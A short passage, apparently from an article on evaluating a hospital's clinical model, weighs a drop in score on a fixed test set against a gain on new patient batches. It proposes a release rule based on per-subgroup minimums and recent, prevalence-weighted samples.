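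Whether that was right depends on which patients the hospital now treats. Between rounds 7 and 11, the model's score fell by 0.035 on the fixed test and rose by 0.039 on new batches. If the batches were equally difficult, which the study doesn't establish, the later version would be better overall for a hospital where more than about half of the patients resemble the new ones. A fixed test set protects against forgetting, but it becomes outdated like any other development data, so a rule that relies on it alone can keep a model fitted to patients the hospital no longer treats. A release rule could instead set a minimum score for each kind of patient and then compare the versions on a recent random sample, with each kind weighted by its current share of patients.
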